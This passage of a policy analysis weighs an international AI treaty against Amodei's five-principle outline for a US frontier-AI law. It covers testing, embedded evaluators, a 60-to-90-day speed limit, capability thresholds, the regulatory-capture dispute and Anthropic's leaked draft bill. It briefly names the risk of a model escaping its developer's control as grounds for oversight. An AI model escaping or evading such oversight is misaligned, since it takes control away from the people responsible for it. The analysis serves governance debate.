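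The treaty would therefore be easy to leave, which would help if researchers solved the safety problem sooner than expected but would be dangerous if one government decided to cheat. Governments' new powers over researchers and data centres would be harder to undo. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They are right to compare the treaty with what would happen without it, but their argument depends on superintelligence arriving fairly soon and obeying whoever built it. If progress stalled for reasons other than the treaty, the surveillance would remain and bring little benefit.

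### Five principles for a federal law

Amodei's outline has five parts. Parekh reports in a newsletter for technology investors that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or even an internal training run, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
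3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of employees would check whether a company's safety practices worked as described.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing.** The agency would block models that reached a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

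The first principle covers models that the public never sees, which matters because a lab can lose control of a model, or thieves can steal it, before release. VandeHei and Allen relay reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

For the fifth, Amodei had also considered limiting the computation that labs use to make models more capable. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that testing and thresholds together come close to a licence to train, and that this far-reaching idea got the least attention.

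Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Companies that complied with it could still be sued for harm they caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in the essay, strongly agrees with both points.

This proposal relies very little on an ideal. Amodei does set a target when he writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", but his list consists of minimum duties that a legislator can compare directly with the present. Lifland thinks that target is out of reach without an international agreement, though his group still supports the first three principles. It also thinks the government should have the power to block models, but it expects officials to face disputed judgments that no administrative process can remove, because the science of assessing these risks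 is so immature.

Congress would have to pass the law, and Trump could still veto it. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the new Congress. Because the idea comes from a lab, it may face more resistance. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI leaders in October as "a monumental political liability" in the eyes of lawmakers and the White House. After the November essay, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Leaders of other companies made related statements that week, but Parekh notes that those from OpenAI asked for shared limits without naming any role for government. A sponsor with no ties to a lab would probably have a better chance of passing the same text.

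The state functions are partly in place. CAISI, the federal testing centre, already examines models, and Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators. The country lacks licensed testers, written thresholds, a route of appeal, and an agency with the legal power and staff to block a training run. Third Way thinks that CAISI's budget is too small for it to assess models systematically, and that any credible scheme depends on funding it properly.

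The order in which the parts are put in place also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a similar list of duties, which OpenAI proposed in June, depended on threshold definitions and assessor institutions that policymakers still had to create. Amodei's list depends on them too. Labs could start writing risk assessments at once and admit evaluators within months, but officials can't enforce a threshold until someone defines it.

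The waiting period applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could avoid it by making many small updates. Suppose the law counted a 10 per cent improvement as significant and a lab improved its model by 3 per cent at a time. No single update would trigger a wait, yet after ten updates the model would be 34 per cent better. Legislators could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that served a full wait.

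### How much a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow

Lifland's group estimated that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are as uncertain as the group's others, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The new Congress doesn't meet until that month, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

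The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks delays on this scale are inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development with driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He says Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days amounts to slowing down to 85, when the driver ought to stop. He was criticising the company's own promise, and the proposed legal wait is four to six times as long. But his objection applies to the law as well, because a two-month delay would also postpone a disaster without preventing it.

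Whether a modest delay has any value depends on how people use it. If testers spend the 60 to 90 days examining a model that nobody is yet using to build its successor, they may find a serious fault while it is still confined to one generation. If they merely wait, Häggström is right and the delay has no value. The speed limit therefore depends on testing and evaluators more than they depend on it.

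### Who gains from the rules

The most prominent critic on the other side is David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology. He called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big labs can absorb fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the scheme would not work for the many small custom models businesses are building.

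The arithmetic behind this is sound. If compliance cost every company a hypothetical $20 million a year, that would be 40 per cent of a company's revenue of $50 million, but 0.4 per cent of a revenue of $5 billion.

But the outline covers only companies at or near the frontier, and Sacks has accepted something like that condition. In October he wrote that some ideas in an earlier Anthropic draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He objected that the draft's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover startups. So part of the dispute is about where to set the threshold, a problem the FRONTIER Act's drafters had already tried to address by adding tests of revenue and spending.

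Safety advocates also reply that small models carry risks too, especially models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. This conflicts with their first reply, because the more small developers a bill exempts to satisfy Sacks, the less it does about downloadable models. Legislators will have to choose. They could reasonably start with the largest companies, where a single inspection covers the most dangerous systems, as long as they admit what the bill leaves out.

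Sacks's charge is also about motive, and the evidence on that is mixed. A company that wanted shelter from competitors and courts would probably ask Congress to override state laws and limit its liability, and Amodei's essay opposes doing either broadly. But Karpf, who has little else in common with Sacks, suspected in September that the company leading the race was writing rules to suit itself. Legislators don't have to settle this. They can keep the parts that would be worth having no matter who proposed them, and let officials who don't owe their jobs to a lab set the thresholds.

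Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that in September Sacks told the labs to go ahead and slow down without pretending they needed anyone's permission, while Speaker Johnson said that safety was the companies' responsibility. Sacks's answer is a fair reply to a lab chief who claims he can't pause, but it is a weak argument against a law, since a lab that slows down can't make its rivals do the same.

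### What a thinner version would look like

Six weeks before the November essay, the press obtained a bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could have paid their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

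Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules later. The comparison with current law is the one that matters, because the government now has broad powers to stop a release, which it has used clumsily, and a narrow statute could remove some of them without putting capable testers in their place.

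Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see in law, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it is asking for. That seems right, since legislators can't otherwise know which missing clauses the company would fight for. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company agreed to change the draft.

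The November outline is stronger on the power to block and on state laws, but it is an essay, and congressional staff already have the October text. So partial adoption is the main danger. Risk assessments and independent evaluators would be useful even if Congress passed nothing else. The power to block would be risky without testers, because officials would have to guess which systems to block. Overriding state laws in exchange for the October version could leave the public worse off than it is now.

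### The two proposals side by side

| | International agreement | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|
| What the ideal is doing | It is a target, at the end of a staged path | Very little. The five duties are a minimum to compare with the present |
| Who could bring it about | The American and Chinese governments, and then most others | Congress and the president. States could enact parts of it |
| State functions that exist | Export controls, intelligence services, experience of nuclear inspection | Voluntary testing by CAISI, some embedded evaluators, state disclosure laws |
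| State functions still missing | A register of chips, a proven way to check their use, accepted inspectors | An agency with power to block, licensed testers, written thresholds, appeals |
| If only part is adopted | An American pause alone buys about six months. A cap without research limits weakens every year | Assessments and evaluators help on their own. Blocking without testers, or overriding state laws, could do harm |
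| Is the step reversible? | The cap is easy to leave, perhaps too easy. Powers over researchers are hard to withdraw | Congress can repeal it, but a bad override of state laws could last for years |
| What a lab should do now | Help to develop ways of checking training runs, and promise to stop if rivals verifiably do | Follow the five duties as far as it can alone, and publish the bill it is asking for |
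| What an advocate should do now | Ask for money for verification and chip tracking, and name the treaty as the goal | Ask for funded testers and a floor that states can exceed, and say what the law won't do |
| Compared with the present | Much better if both sides can verify it, but not yet on offer | Better, if Congress funds it and keeps it a floor |

An advocate can support both proposals. Evaluators who learn to check a training run at an American lab would know a good deal about checking one in Shenzhen. The waiting period is also a first attempt at a rule the treaty lacks, on using existing models for AI research. The two proposals conflict over what to say in public. Amodei opposes stopping, so opponents may quote him against a treaty campaigner who joins his coalition. She can support his bill and say in the same testimony that she disagrees with him about stopping.

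### Changing one input at a time

These verdicts rest on guesses about how capable the agency will be, whether rivals comply and how fast AI improves.

**Agency capacity.** In the example of the thin licensing office, a licence did net harm when labs relaxed and officials caught less than 37.5 per cent of what the labs missed. Amodei's outline has some protection against this, because embedded evaluators would notice if a lab cut its own testing. A weak agency would therefore make the law less useful but not harmful. But if the agency were weak and the labs also chose and paid the evaluators, nobody independent would be checking, and the present arrangement might be better. A more capable agency wouldn't change the verdict on the treaty, because excellent inspectors can't create the political will, though they would remove one excuse for refusing to negotiate.

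**Rivals' compliance.** This input can reverse the verdict on the treaty. Score a treaty that both sides keep at 100 points and the present arrangement at 0. If the other side cheats and inspectors catch it, the treaty collapses and the score returns to 0. If it cheats undetected, the honest side has stopped while its rival races ahead, which scores −150. (All these figures are invented for illustration.) With c as the chance of cheating and d as the chance that inspectors detect it, the treaty is better than the present when

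100(1 − c) − 150c(1 − d) > 0.

Inspectors need to catch only a third of cheats if c is 0.5, but about 83 per cent if c is 0.8. Good inspection also discourages cheating, so money spent on it has two benefits. A government that trusts its rival very little can still have good reason to sign, but only if its inspectors are very good.

Compliance matters less for Amodei's law, because American rivals would have to obey it and nobody expects Chinese labs to. The exception is the waiting period. With an American lead of 6 to 12 months, a two-month delay would use up 17 to 33 per cent of it. If the lead shrank to three months, the same delay would use up two thirds. Someone who thinks the lead itself keeps people safe should then want a shorter wait, or one that depends on what Chinese labs do, so the agency would need the power to shorten the wait as well as lengthen it. The other four principles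 would still be worth having.

**The speed of AI progress.** Faster progress makes Amodei's law more urgent and its wait stricter. If a lab finished a new frontier model every 45 days (again, an invented figure), a 90-day wait would keep its researchers two generations behind. But if the law came into force in 2029, the labs might already have automated their research, and the law's speed limit would have little effect. Advocates who expect this should put more effort into the states, which can act sooner. Amodei intends his principles to apply to state laws too.

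For the treaty, fast progress could reverse the verdict even if every government wanted to sign. At a threefold improvement each year, the illustrative model that takes 1,000 chips today would fall below the 16-chip limit within four years, and at sixfold in a little over two. Eventually ordinary computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could or should monitor those. The treaty would then be the wrong target, and its supporters would need a different plan. Slower progress would help them by giving engineers time to develop ways to verify compliance. A campaigner for the treaty should therefore check estimates of algorithmic progress at least as often as the polls, and should decide now what rate would persuade her to give up the treaty.
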